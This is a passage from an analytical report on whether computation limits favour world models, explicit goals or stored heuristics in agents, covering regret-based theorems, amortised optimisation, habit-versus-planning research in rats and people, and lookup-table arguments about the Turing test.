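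The result also holds for agents that can't see. The goals have no deadline, so after pressing a button the robot can move at random. It will eventually make all its pushes, and its chance of success is as high as that of a robot that walks straight to the door. The robot's knowledge matters only when it chooses the first button, so the proof works even if every state looks the same to it. The paper points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead of true states, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing its environment. The paper also warns that the result might be false if slowness were penalised, as it is in the definition of a bounded optimum.

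The size of the goals is another obstacle for a limited machine. The goal about N pushes has 2<sup>N</sup> entries when written out as a list of acceptable sequences, which is over a million for 20 pushes. Unless someone supplies a shorthand, the machine may not be able to read the goal.

The same paper shows that goals with only two sequences are enough, such as "r openings in a row, or s failures in a row". An optimal robot compares p<sup>r</sup> with (1 − p)<sup>s</sup>. If p = 0.3 and s = 100, it prefers the openings when r = 29 and the failures when r = 30, which shows that p is between 0.297 and 0.302. However, all these chances of success are below 10<sup>−15</sup>, so the wrong choice hardly changes the robot's average score. At r = 29 it still counts as a failure rate of more than 50%, because the failure rate is relative. A program that had to make the best use of a small memory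 would not use any instructions on such a goal. The longer goals about at most k openings don't have this problem, because one of the two buttons always gives at least an even chance of success.

### One reward instead of many goals

A chess program has one goal, so theorems about agents that can pursue many goals may not apply to it. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much an observer learns about the environment by seeing a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. The reward depends on the state and adds up over time. The policy is deterministic and has no memory, so it assigns one action to each state. Before seeing the policy, the observer considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely.

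With n states and m actions there are m<sup>n</sup> such policies, and Harwood and colleagues prove that each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Suppose that in some environment it is best to go left in state 1. Swapping the effects of left and right in that state gives an equally likely environment where it is best to go right there and the best action in every other state is unchanged. Swaps like this turn the set of environments where one policy is optimal into the set where any other policy is optimal. Ties are too rare to affect the result. Knowing the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/m<sup>n</sup> of what they were, which gives exactly n · log₂ m bits of information about the environment, whatever the reward function.

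The policy reveals far less information than a full model contains. With 20 states and 5 actions, it reveals about 46 bits, while a full model has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. Storing a list of 20 actions, one for each state, takes exactly that many bits, so an agent that stores only this list satisfies the theorem.

The result depends on the observer's initial ignorance. It still holds if some environments are more likely than others, as long as relabelling the actions doesn't change the probabilities. In a world where going right is usually best, the observer would learn less from the optimal policy. The theorem also covers only exactly optimal policies. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much a nearly optimal policy reveals, so for now the theorem has no consequence for a limited machine whose best program is even slightly suboptimal.

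### Low regret compared with what?

The other theorems, like Richens and colleagues' failure rate, compare an agent with an optimum that ignores limits on computation. Richens and Everitt measure how far the agent's expected utility falls below that of an optimal policy, and Harwood and colleagues require the agent to reach the maximum over all policies of the kind they study. These comparisons all include policies that a given machine would be too slow or too small to run.

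A bounded optimum has, by definition, zero regret relative to the other programs its machine can run, but that isn't enough for any of the theorems to apply. Suppose a machine can run only one program, which always presses the green button. That program is the bounded optimum for the machine, even though it contains no information about the door.

What matters is the regret of the bounded optimum against the unbounded one,

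( V(f<sub>opt</sub>) − V(Agent(l<sub>opt</sub>, M)) ) / V(f<sub>opt</sub>),

which measures what the machine's limits cost. If the unbounded optimum succeeds 90% of the time and the best feasible program 54% of the time, the program's regret is zero by the feasible standard and 0.4 by the standard of the theorems. The conclusions follow only if the latter figure is low enough.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues also requires the guarantee to hold for each goal separately. A program that maximises its average score may do better on some goals by failing completely on others. In their own experiment, agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions learned a model from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and then planned with it. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. Even so, the average error of the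 recovery procedure's estimates fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents on short goals to 0.031 for the most experienced on long ones.

Those errors can be compared with the error of an observer who ignores the agent and estimates every transition probability as zero. The probabilities of the 20 next states add up to 1, so this observer's average error is 1/20, or 0.05. The models recovered from agents with 3,000 training steps or fewer never did better than that. Average error makes the zero estimate look better than it is, because at least 15 of the 20 next states are impossible after any given action, and a model full of zeros is useless for planning. Still, a bound on average error that is no better than 1/20 gives no evidence that such an agent knows anything.

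Richens and colleagues also give a version of their result in which the agent only needs to do well according to its own model of the environment. The procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. An agent with a crude model might meet this condition more easily, but its performance is still compared with that of the best policy under that model, regardless of how long that policy takes to compute.

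### How low average regret must be

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the guarantee on every goal with a limit on average regret. This condition suits a program chosen for its average score. The goals are again bets on whether a transition will happen at most k times or more than k times in n attempts. The average weights all states, actions, next states and values of k equally. The agent may randomise, and its regret is again measured against the unbounded optimum.

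The proof rests on what a wrong bet costs. If the better option succeeds with probability ¾ and the worse with ¼, an agent that always picks the worse one has a regret of 1 − (¼)/(¾) = ⅔. More generally, if the better chance is ½ + γ, a wrong bet has a regret of c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). Nayebi then deals separately with the close bets and the clear ones:

1. Near the switching point, both options have a chance close to ½. Wrong bets there cost little, so the proof allows the agent to get all of them wrong. The number of such bets grows only with the square root of n.
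2. Further away, each wrong bet costs at least c. An average regret of r therefore leaves room for wrong bets on at most a fraction r/c of the values of k.
3. Each wrong bet moves the estimated switching point by at most 1, and so moves the estimated probability by at most 1/n.

Adding these up gives

average error ≤ t/√n + r/c + a term of about 3.5/n,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). The observer can choose any γ between 0 and ½. With γ = ¼, c is 0.667 and t is 1.73.

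With n = 400 attempts, t/√n = 1.73/20 = 0.087. An average regret of 0.02 adds 0.02/0.667 = 0.030, for a total of 0.117. An average regret of 0.5 adds 0.75, for a total of 0.837. The last term adds about 0.009 to each total.

For an environment with |S| states, estimating every transition probability as zero gives an average error of 1/|S|. At a regret of 0.5, the bound is larger than this for any environment with two or more states, whatever the values of γ and n, so it is uninformative. At a regret of 0.02, it is smaller than 1/|S| only if there are at most seven states. A sharper bound, which uses the fact that the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, raises this limit to eleven.

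Rearranging the simpler form shows how low the regret must be:

r < c · (1/|S| − t/√n − 3.5/n).

With 20 states and n = 400, the right-hand side is negative, so in this form even perfect bets would not be enough. With n = 10,000, the average regret must be below about 2.2%. For any n and γ, the regret must be below 1/|S|, because c is always less than 1.

A better proof could not raise this last limit much, because a limited agent could look nearly perfect on this test without having a model. An agent that always bets on "at most k" is wrong only when k is below the switching point. This is true of about a fraction p of the values of k, where p is the transition's probability, and p averages 1/|S|. The agent's average regret is therefore below 1/|S|, which is less than 0.1% with a thousand states. Giving more weight to frequent transitions would reveal that the agent has no model, but Nayebi's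 theorem weights all transitions equally.

Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of the state. An optimal agent makes the same simple bet whether a future observation has a chance of 0.6 or 0.9, so simple bets can't recover the probabilities. To estimate them, one can offer the agent a choice between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of r, the average squared error is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.02, this limits the root-mean-square error to about 0.2, or to 0.05 if the agent chooses perfectly.

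### The theorems in reverse

If low regret requires certain information, an agent that can't store that information can't have low regret. Used this way, the theorems apply directly to agents with limited computation.

Suppose an environment has 1,000 states and 10 actions. Each action in each state leads to one of two known next states, one with probability 0.3 and the other with 0.7, and there is no pattern to which is more likely. The environment is then defined by 10,000 yes-or-no facts, so there are 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible environments. By the bound of Richens and colleagues, a deterministic agent with a failure rate of at most 10% on goals with six attempts reveals every probability to within 0.2, which is just enough to tell 0.3 from 0.7. Each program gives one set of answers, so it can succeed in at most one of these environments. A machine with 9,990 bits of memory can hold any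 one of 2<sup>9,990</sup> programs, so it can succeed in at most about one environment in a thousand, even with the best program for each. Learning during the task doesn't help, because the agent has to commit to an answer before it has tried anything.

The machine still has a bounded-optimal program in each of the other environments, but that program must fail more than 10% of the time on some of the goals. The argument requires that the likelier next state follow no simple rule, because otherwise a few lines of code could encode all 10,000 facts.

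Nayebi proves a similar limit for what an agent remembers during a run. Suppose a robot passes a red or a blue lamp and later reaches a door that looks the same in either case. The door opens with probability ¾ after red and ¼ after blue, and the robot must bet on whether it will open. If the robot has forgotten the colour, it has to choose its bet with the same probabilities in both cases, and its regret averages ⅓ over the two whatever those probabilities are. If a tenth of the test situations are like this, forgetting the colour adds at least 0.033 to the average regret.

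The theorem implies that an agent that forgets many such distinctions can't have low regret, but not that the best program for a small memory keeps them all. That program may well forget the colour of the lamp if the door rarely matters and something else is more useful to remember.

### A table that passes every test

The proofs use only an agent's choices, so the theorems apply to the lookup table from the first section as well as to the planner that filled it in. However, a table covering every goal up to a large depth would be impossibly big.

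The table can be small for the goals that Nayebi's proof uses. With 20 states, 5 actions and 400 attempts, there are 20 × 5 × 20 × 401 = 802,000 bets, which take about 100 kilobytes to store at one bit each. While it runs, the agent only looks up one bit to place its bet and then moves at random, which is optimal for goals without a deadline. It therefore has zero regret on the whole set of goals, and an observer can recover the transition probabilities from its bets.

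The table also compresses well. For each state, action and next state, the agent could store only the value of k at which the best bet changes. That takes 2,000 numbers of nine bits each, or 18,000 bits. Dividing each number by 400 gives an estimate of a transition probability, so the compressed table is a world model in a direct sense. But the agent would use it only to check whether k is above or below a stored number, which barely counts as planning.

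Richens and colleagues note that a neural network's policy is a function of its internal activity, so any model an observer can recover from the policy must be present in that activity in some form. We can learn what form it takes, and whether the network uses it to plan, only by examining the internals of trained networks.

The theorems also put no lower limit on computation per decision. The agent with the table needs almost none, but it needs extra steps in the environment as a result. If its random moves try all 100 combinations of state and action equally often, it takes about 40,000 steps to complete 400 attempts at one of them. Any reasonable deadline would rule it out and favour an agent that can find its way back to the right state.

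## The case that heuristics and stored answers are optimal under compute limits

The agent with the compressed table bets perfectly while computing almost nothing. Defenders of heuristics and stored answers think most good agents work similarly.

In *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, argues that an agent that literally maximised expected utility would have to evaluate every action open to it. DragonGod accepts that planning works in "simple" environments such as chess and Go, which have no hidden information or chance, but argues that the number of cases explodes in "rich" environments such as the real world. An agent with ten actions at each step has a million sequences to compare if it looks six steps ahead. If each action can have three results, those sequences can play out in 729 million ways. DragonGod thinks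 this difficulty comes from computational complexity itself, so better algorithms won't remove it.

Training and evolution select agents by some score, called the selection metric. An agent that has fully internalised this metric wants exactly what it rewards, but still has no time to work out which action serves that goal best. DragonGod concludes that even this agent would mostly run heuristics that had gone with high scores in the past, and would plan only occasionally. DragonGod adds that real agents don't usually internalise the metric anyway. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but our ancestors had no concept of it and came to want things that tended to go with it. DragonGod offers this as a description of existing systems and admits to not knowing what they would become with much more computation.

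This argument rules out exact maximisation, but it doesn't show that heuristics beat a partial search of the kind chess programs use. Whether they do depends on how much compute each method uses and how well it scores.

### Planning afresh or learning in advance

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* compares the two methods. Direct optimisation computes an answer on the spot for each new situation, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of moves and replies. Amortised optimisation starts from a set of situations with good answers and learns a function that maps one to the other. In symbols, with U(x, a) for the value of action a in situation x:

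direct: find the a that maximises U(x, a), again for every x;

amortised: choose parameters φ once, so that f<sub>φ</sub>(x) is close to the good answer across the examples, then act on f<sub>φ</sub>(x).

In this report, planning means optimising actions directly, and the learned function f<sub>φ</sub> is usually a stored policy. The word "amortised" refers to spreading the computation used in training over all later decisions.

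Millidge gives two reasons why amortisation takes little compute. A decision needs only one pass through a network, however hard the original problem was. Amortisation also turns inference, which current algorithms often do badly, into fitting a function to examples, which they do well. The compute a planner needs rises steeply when it can't see the whole state, because it has to plan for every state it might be in. Planning also works badly with continuous actions, such as setting the angle of a robot's joint, but Millidge suspects this is only because researchers haven't found the right algorithms.

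A learned function saves computation compared with planning, but even with unlimited computation it only becomes the best possible description of its training examples, whereas a planner finds the best action. If none of the examples contains a good answer, extra computation makes the function better at reproducing mediocre ones. Learning also needs far more data, so planning has the advantage when data is scarce. With enough computing power, a tree-search program can play excellent chess from the rules alone, but a learned function would need millions of games.

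Millidge forecasts that advanced AI will most likely be "a primarily amortized hybrid", though he calls himself highly uncertain. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, already combines learned functions with search. One function suggests which moves to search first, and another estimates how good a position is, so that the search can stop early. DragonGod points out that a planner can also help the learner by producing better examples for it to learn from.

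One reader of DragonGod's post objected that people plan well when they want to, and that MuZero, another DeepMind program, plans using learned functions. The reader sees amortisation as one of several tools for steering towards outcomes. Both sides expect hybrids of planning and learned functions, but they disagree about how much the learned part contributes. It can contribute a great deal, since some networks play strong chess without search.

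### When a stored answer pays for itself

Suppose planning takes 1,000 operations per decision, and preparing and storing an answer takes the equivalent of 50,000. If looking up the answer costs next to nothing, each recurrence of the situation saves 1,000 operations, and storage pays after

50,000 / 1,000 = 50 recurrences.

If retrieval itself costs 200 operations, each recurrence saves only 800, and the answer pays for itself at the 63rd.

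Some situations recur more often than others. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions over its lifetime in 10,000 kinds of situation, and the second most common kind arises half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The most common kind then arises about 10,200 times, and the kind at rank *r* about 10,200/*r* times. This falls to 50 at rank 204, so the agent should store answers for the 204 most common kinds and plan in the other 9,796. Its stored answers cover 2% of the kinds of situation but 60% of its decisions.

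| Strategy | Preparing answers (million operations) | Planning (million operations) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan every time | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Store every answer | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Store the 204 commonest | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Storing answers saves computation here only because some situations are much more common than others. If all 10,000 were equally common, each would arise ten times, and planning every time would take the least computation. Storage also becomes more useful over a longer life. Over a million decisions, it saves computation for the 2,043 most common situations, which account for 84% of decisions.

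A learned function does better than a list of stored answers because the same preparation can serve many similar situations. If a rule takes 50,000 operations to learn and handles 25 related situations, each situation needs to arise only twice on average for the rule to save as much computation as it took to learn.

If a programmer supplies the answers, the work of preparing them doesn't count against the bounded optimum, so only memory limits how many the agent should store. With room for the 1,000 most common answers, it can cover 76% of its decisions.

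The calculation assumes that a stored answer is as good as a planned one and stays good. If changes in the environment make answers obsolete after 30 recurrences, no stored answer saves as much computation as it uses.

### Where the answers come from

Something has to work out the answers before an agent can store them. If only a planner with a world model can do that, a world model is still needed, but before the answers are stored rather than when the agent uses them.

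Trial and error offers a way round. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe a method they call caching. For each action in each situation, the agent stores one number, Q, which estimates the reward that will eventually follow. After each step it moves the number part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the best number stored for the situation it has reached:

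Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Suppose a rat has to press a lever, which delivers a food pellet, and then put its head into the food tray to get it. The food has a value of 1, α is ½, and the stored values of pressing the lever and entering the tray both start at 0. After the first success, the value of entering the tray rises to 0.5, but the value of pressing the lever stays at 0 because the tray's value was still 0 when the rat pressed it. After the second success, the lever's value is 0.25 and the tray's is 0.75. After the third, they are 0.5 and 0.875, and eventually both approach 1. The rat then presses the lever even though its stored values don't represent the fact that pressing leads to food. Caching therefore needs no model, but it learns slowly from experience because information about the reward moves back only one step per trial.

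A planner may help train the stored values. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of the neuroscience, describes proposals in which the planning system does this, for instance by supplying replayed examples. In that case the objection is right about how the agent learns, but it doesn't affect what the finished program does when it decides. For an agent that learns while it acts, the planner's work does count, and the 50-recurrence threshold applies.

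Shard theory applies this account of learning to values as well as actions. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", which they call shards. When a friend's smile triggers a person's reward system, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Over time this builds a friendship shard, which affects the person's decisions in similar situations.

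Millidge reads shard theory as a description of amortised agents, which repeat and generalise what earned reward in the past without calculating what will earn it next. That reading leaves out part of the theory, because Pope and Turner's shards can also bid for or against plans that a world model has evaluated. Shards are heuristics about what to aim for, and they can work with a planner. The theory bears more directly on coherent preferences, because if different contexts activate different values, a person's choices across contexts need not fit one utility function. But the smile example only illustrates the theory, and the large amount of computation that planning needs doesn't by itself show that values form this way.

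### Brooks's robots and Kirsh's reply

Brooks came to his view that the world is its own best model by building robots. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, explains how they work. Each robot has many small controllers, each tuned to an easily detected cue, and fixed wiring determines which takes priority. One controller halts the robot when something looms ahead. On a robot that collects cola cans, another moves the hand when the image stops flowing past and a streak of red appears. No part of the robot predicts what its actions will do, though it seems to choose among goals. It also does less perceptual processing, since it may be able to recognise a door from just two opposite corners.

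Brooks proposed that about 97% of human activity works like this. He argued mainly against the objective world model that traditional AI called for, in which the agent identifies separate entities and tracks them over time. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) quotes a passage in which he notes that critics often took him to reject every kind of internal representation.

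Kirsh grants that cues are enough for a surprising range of tasks. In a jigsaw puzzle, a player can see on the spot whether a piece fits, and a correct placement never blocks a later one, so looking ahead gains nothing. The method works as long as local cues pick out actions that have no irreversible bad effects. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity in which they often don't:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict;
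- preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses;
- following advice or a recipe, which someone else has written from another point of view;
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot;
- creative activity, including much of language.

Making tea for guests involves both kinds of control. Pouring and stirring may need only cues, but getting out the right number of cups requires knowing how many people are coming.

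Kirsh also denies that thinking is always slow. A speaker chooses each word from among dozens within a few hundred milliseconds, and that choice must involve concepts of some sort.

Kirsh also argues that a table of stored answers can become too large. The right way to grasp an object depends on its shape, hardness, smoothness and weight. With 1,000 shapes and ten levels of each other property, a table of grasps would need a million entries. Kirsh thinks it more likely that we compute the grasp when we need it, from features such as the object's centre of mass. This counts against tables but not against stored policies in general, because a program can compute a grasp directly from such features without comparing the outcomes of different grasps.

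Kirsh's example of a radio repairer comes closer to planning. The repairer follows standard procedures for common faults. When those fail, the repairer reasons about how the radio works, since the same symptom can need different repairs. A robot without a model would need a separate response for every such case. Kirsh argues that a designer could fill such a large store of responses systematically only by using concepts first and then hiding them in the finished program.

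The repairer's difficulty is a general weakness of stored answers, which may fail in unfamiliar situations. Millidge concedes that neural networks almost certainly can't generalise arbitrarily far beyond their training. How much this matters depends on how often unfamiliar situations occur. In a made-up example, a stored policy scores 95 in familiar situations and 20 in unfamiliar ones, while a hurried planner scores 85 in both. The stored policy has the higher average if fewer than about 13% of situations are unfamiliar. The theorem of Richens and Everitt applies to agents that adapt well to every alteration of their environment, so it would not apply to this stored policy.

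An agent that can recognise an unfamiliar situation and switch to planning does better than one that only uses stored answers or only plans. If 5% of situations are unfamiliar, the stored policy averages 91.25, the planner 85 and the combination 94.5. The combined agent needs enough memory for both methods and a way to recognise unfamiliar situations with little computation. It also has a world model, which it uses in that 5% of situations. In this form, the case for stored answers concerns how seldom the best limited agent uses its world model and doesn't settle whether it has one.

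### Habit and planning in rats

Animals have limited brains and a long history of selection, so their behaviour is some evidence about what works under such limits. Psychologists can tell a habit from a plan by making the reward less attractive. They train hungry rats to press a lever for food, then either feed the rats their fill of that food or pair it with illness. Finally they let the rats press the lever again but deliver no food, so the rats can't learn anything new about what pressing brings. A rat that plans should foresee the unwanted food and press less, while a rat that acts on a cached value should keep pressing, because that value hasn't changed.

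In the experiments that Daw and colleagues review, moderately trained rats press a lever less after the food it delivers loses its value, while extensively trained rats keep pressing. However, rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to the change even after long training. Entering the food magazine, the act that comes just before the reward, also remains sensitive, though the evidence for this is weaker. Damage to different brain regions affects the two systems separately. Rats with damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, never form the habit. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes rats insensitive to the change even after moderate training.

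Daw and colleagues explain this pattern by supposing that the brain uses whichever system has the more certain estimate. In their simulations, the planner learns where each action leads and searches through the results, while the cache stores values. Each system also tracks the uncertainty of its estimates. The planner learns more from each trial, so its estimates are more certain early on. But the model adds some error for every step of search, to represent the shortcuts a real brain must take. In 250 simulated runs with one lever, the cache's estimate eventually became more certain than the planner's for the lever press, which is two steps from the food. The planner's estimate remained more certain for entering the magazine, one step away. In 1,000 runs with two actions and two foods, the planner's estimates remained more certain for both steps, because the same amount of experience was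 spread over more possibilities.

The pattern resembles the break-even calculation, although Daw and colleagues compare accuracy rather than numbers of operations. In both cases, an answer is worth storing when the situation it applies to recurs often enough. A long-trained rat with one lever has met the same situation many times, while a rat with two actions has met each situation less often. This complicates DragonGod's claim about rich environments. A richer task increases the computation needed for planning, but it also leaves less experience for learning each stored answer, and in these rats the second effect was stronger.

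Daw and colleagues designed their model to explain a qualitative pattern and did not fit it to precise measurements. The cache eventually overtakes search on the lever press, but this result depends on the error assumed in search. Habits also appear less reliably than the model might suggest. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) notes that many studies found no habit even after extensive training.

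### Weighing speed against accuracy

Comparing uncertainties ignores the time that planning takes. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) includes that time in its model. The agent plans only if the expected gain from knowing an action's true value exceeds the reward it gives up by waiting, which is the planning time multiplied by the average rate of reward.

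Suppose an agent's stored values put action A at 5.5, and B at either 2 or 8 with equal chances. By habit the agent picks A, since B averages 5. Planning would reveal B's true value, and half the time the agent would switch to B and gain 2.5, for an average gain of 1.25. If planning takes two seconds and the agent usually gets a reward of 0.5 per second, it loses 1 during the delay, so planning is worthwhile. At 1 per second it loses 2 and should follow its habit. With more experience it might learn that B is worth between 4.8 and 5.2. Planning could then never change its choice, so it should follow its habit even when the reward rate is low.

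Rats at a fork in a maze behave roughly as this model predicts. Early in training they pause and turn their heads from one path to the other, and the pauses become much rarer with practice. However, Keramati and colleagues assume that planning yields perfect information, and they acknowledge that this assumption fails in some experiments, such as those where the correct choice suddenly reverses.

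Testing the same idea in people required a different method, because planning doesn't improve results in the standard laboratory task for separating planning from habit, as Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) showed in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*. A participant who never planned in that task may have been making good use of limited effort. The following year, *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* reported two experiments in which people planned more when planning was the more accurate method, especially when the rewards were larger.

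The finding that people plan more when rewards are larger has held up. *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* (2022) tested it with Bayes factors, which give how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. The Bayes factor for more planning at high stakes was 6.9 million when the task's structure was stable and 19.3 when it kept changing. People also planned less overall when the structure kept changing. Daw and colleagues had predicted that unexpected changes would favour planning, because it needs less data, but a planner also has to relearn its model after each change, which takes effort.

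Complexity has a similar double effect. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (2019) found that people planned more as the task grew more complex, but fell back on stored values when it was both complex and uncertain. The fallback is closer to what DragonGod expects of rich environments. A review, *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026), describes an account in which uncertainty and effort both enter a single cost-benefit calculation.

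### Doubts about human habits

Experimenters have found it hard to make people form habits in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to do so by extra training, the method that works in rats. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports a different test, in which the action that had earned a reward now prevented it, but this didn't detect habits either.

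The opposite mistake is also possible. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters may not fully remove the value of a reward. A participant who still wants the reward has a good reason to keep responding, and this goal-directed behavior will look like habit. These results weaken the evidence that people switch from planning to habit with practice. They don't show that people plan most of their actions, because a few laboratory sessions are a poor substitute for years of practice at everyday tasks such as tying shoelaces.

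Researchers also disagree about what people store. *Hybrid neural-cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) combined neural networks with conventional psychological models to analyse a large set of human choices. The successful models needed flexible memories of past events, which casts doubt on accounts in which people only update one number per action.

Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) summarises the psychologist Anne Collins's account of how people learn in simple reward tasks. In her account, they combine a fast working memory that has little capacity with a slow process that strengthens whatever they have done before, whether or not it was rewarded. Neither part computes the value of an action. Working memory steers early choices towards the rewarded ones, which repetition then strengthens. Collins's evidence comes from seven data sets covering hundreds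 of participants. In simulations, the combination came close to the behaviour of an agent that learns values.

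## The case that compute limits favour compression, models and goals

Stored answers save computation when situations recur. In a long conversation, the same history hardly ever recurs, because every reply multiplies the number of possible histories. An agent with too little memory to store an answer for each one has to compress what it knows. Compression may then favour one model that serves many tasks, and an agent with such a model may come to search for actions that achieve an explicit goal. The step to compression is much better supported than the step to explicit goals.

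### How big the table would be

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes the best-known lookup table in philosophy. It is designed for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. In Block's example, programmers write down every hour-long conversation in which one side's remarks all make sense. The machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next sentence from it. It would pass the test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers had done all the thinking.

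Block estimated that if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour-long conversation contains 100 of them, this list would have 10<sup>1500</sup> entries. A smaller machine could store only one reply to each thing the judge might type. The judge types half of the sentences, so this machine would still need about 10<sup>750</sup> branches. The size was not a problem for Block, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence and needed the machine only to be logically possible.

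A bounded optimum has to fit on a real machine. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a table could keep talking. He estimated that speech carries about 16.7 bits of information per second, so after *t* seconds there are 2<sup>16.7t</sup> possible conversations. If each takes up only one bit, a memory of M bits lasts for

t = log₂ M / 16.7 seconds.

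Each doubling of the memory adds only 0.06 seconds. A laptop with a terabyte of storage would last 2.6 seconds. A memory the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (far smaller than any particle), would last 37 seconds, or 27 allowing for the time signals take to cross it.

This table could meet a limit on run time, but it would need too much memory, and filling it in would exhaust any training budget. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that nobody would need to think up the replies, because a program could generate them from a working model of a mind. That program would still have to produce every entry.

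Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, studied what could replace the impossible table, using a task simpler than conversation. A person who can't add receives twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum by following a book. A book that lists every answer needs 10<sup>200</sup> entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. But the person needs only a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for combining them. Levesque argues that anyone who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, and that any other book small enough to exist would also teach some form of addition.

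One of his examples is a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, which is about 10<sup>20</sup> entries and close to the limit of what anyone could build. A person could use it to add twenty numbers by working through them and keeping track of carries, which is ordinary addition with very large digits. But to add only two numbers, the person would just look up the answer. Whether a task requires a procedure therefore depends on how many different inputs it has.

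Some philosophers extend this reasoning to conversation. As *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* explains, they hold that a compact program could pass the Turing test only if it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Nobody has proved this, and complexity theorists can't even rule out that every program able to pass needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested that an efficient program might exist but take exponential work to find, in which case the scarce resource would be training computation rather than memory.

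The addition example also shows that compression alone does not establish that an agent has a world model or goals. The pamphlet replaces 10<sup>200</sup> stored answers, but it is still a stored policy, only a compact one, and someone who uses it never predicts the effects of an action or compares outcomes.

### Treating different situations alike

An agent can also save resources by giving up some accuracy. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, describe an agent that pays for every bit of information that its choice of action carries about its situation. It maximises

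average utility − λ · I(W; A),

where λ is the price of a bit. The mutual information I(W; A) measures how much an observer would learn about the situation W by seeing the action A. If information is free, the agent picks the best action for each situation. If information is extremely expensive, it behaves the same way everywhere. At prices in between, it sorts situations into groups and responds alike to all those in a group, which Genewein and colleagues call abstraction.

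Their example is a shop that sees what a customer has bought and recommends something else. The 13 possible purchases fall into four categories, such as computers and fruit, and the categories belong to two broader groups, electronics and food. The ideal recommendation for each purchase, such as a sleeve for a laptop, is worth 3. The best-selling item in the right category is worth 2.2, and the best-selling item in the right broad group 1.6. Suppose that all 13 purchases are equally common and that a recommendation from the wrong group is worth nothing. Four simple rules then compare as follows.

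| What the shop recommends | Bits used | Value | Net value at 0.3 per bit | Net value at 0.5 per bit | Net value at 0.7 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal item | 3.70 | 3.00 | 1.89 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Best seller in the category | 1.99 | 2.20 | 1.60 | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| Best seller in the broad group | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| The same food item every time | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

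As the penalty on information increases, the best of these rules changes from recommending ideal items to recommending categories and then broad groups. The change is gradual because the true optimum in the model randomises between recommendations.

For one kind of algorithm, these bits correspond to computing time. Suppose the agent draws candidate actions at random from its usual mix until one passes a test. An action that takes *k* bits to single out requires at least 2<sup>k</sup> draws on average, which is 13 for the ideal item and two for a broad group. In general, though, an answer that contains little information can still take a long time to compute. Whether White can force a win from a given chess position is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit, but finding it could take longer than the age of the universe. The model is therefore good evidence that a limit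 on information leads to abstraction, but weaker evidence about limits on running time or program length. The shop also doesn't need to predict anything, so its abstractions are part of a policy and don't require a world model.

### One map for many destinations

A model becomes more useful when an agent has many tasks in the same environment. Suppose a delivery robot works in a town with 1,000 junctions and four roads out of each. To reach one fixed destination, it can store a policy that lists which road to take at each junction, which takes two bits per junction, or 2,000 bits. A map that lists where all 4,000 roads lead takes about ten bits per road, or 40,000 bits. With more than 20 destinations, the map takes less memory than a separate policy for each one. With 1,000 destinations, the policies take 50 times as much memory as the map.

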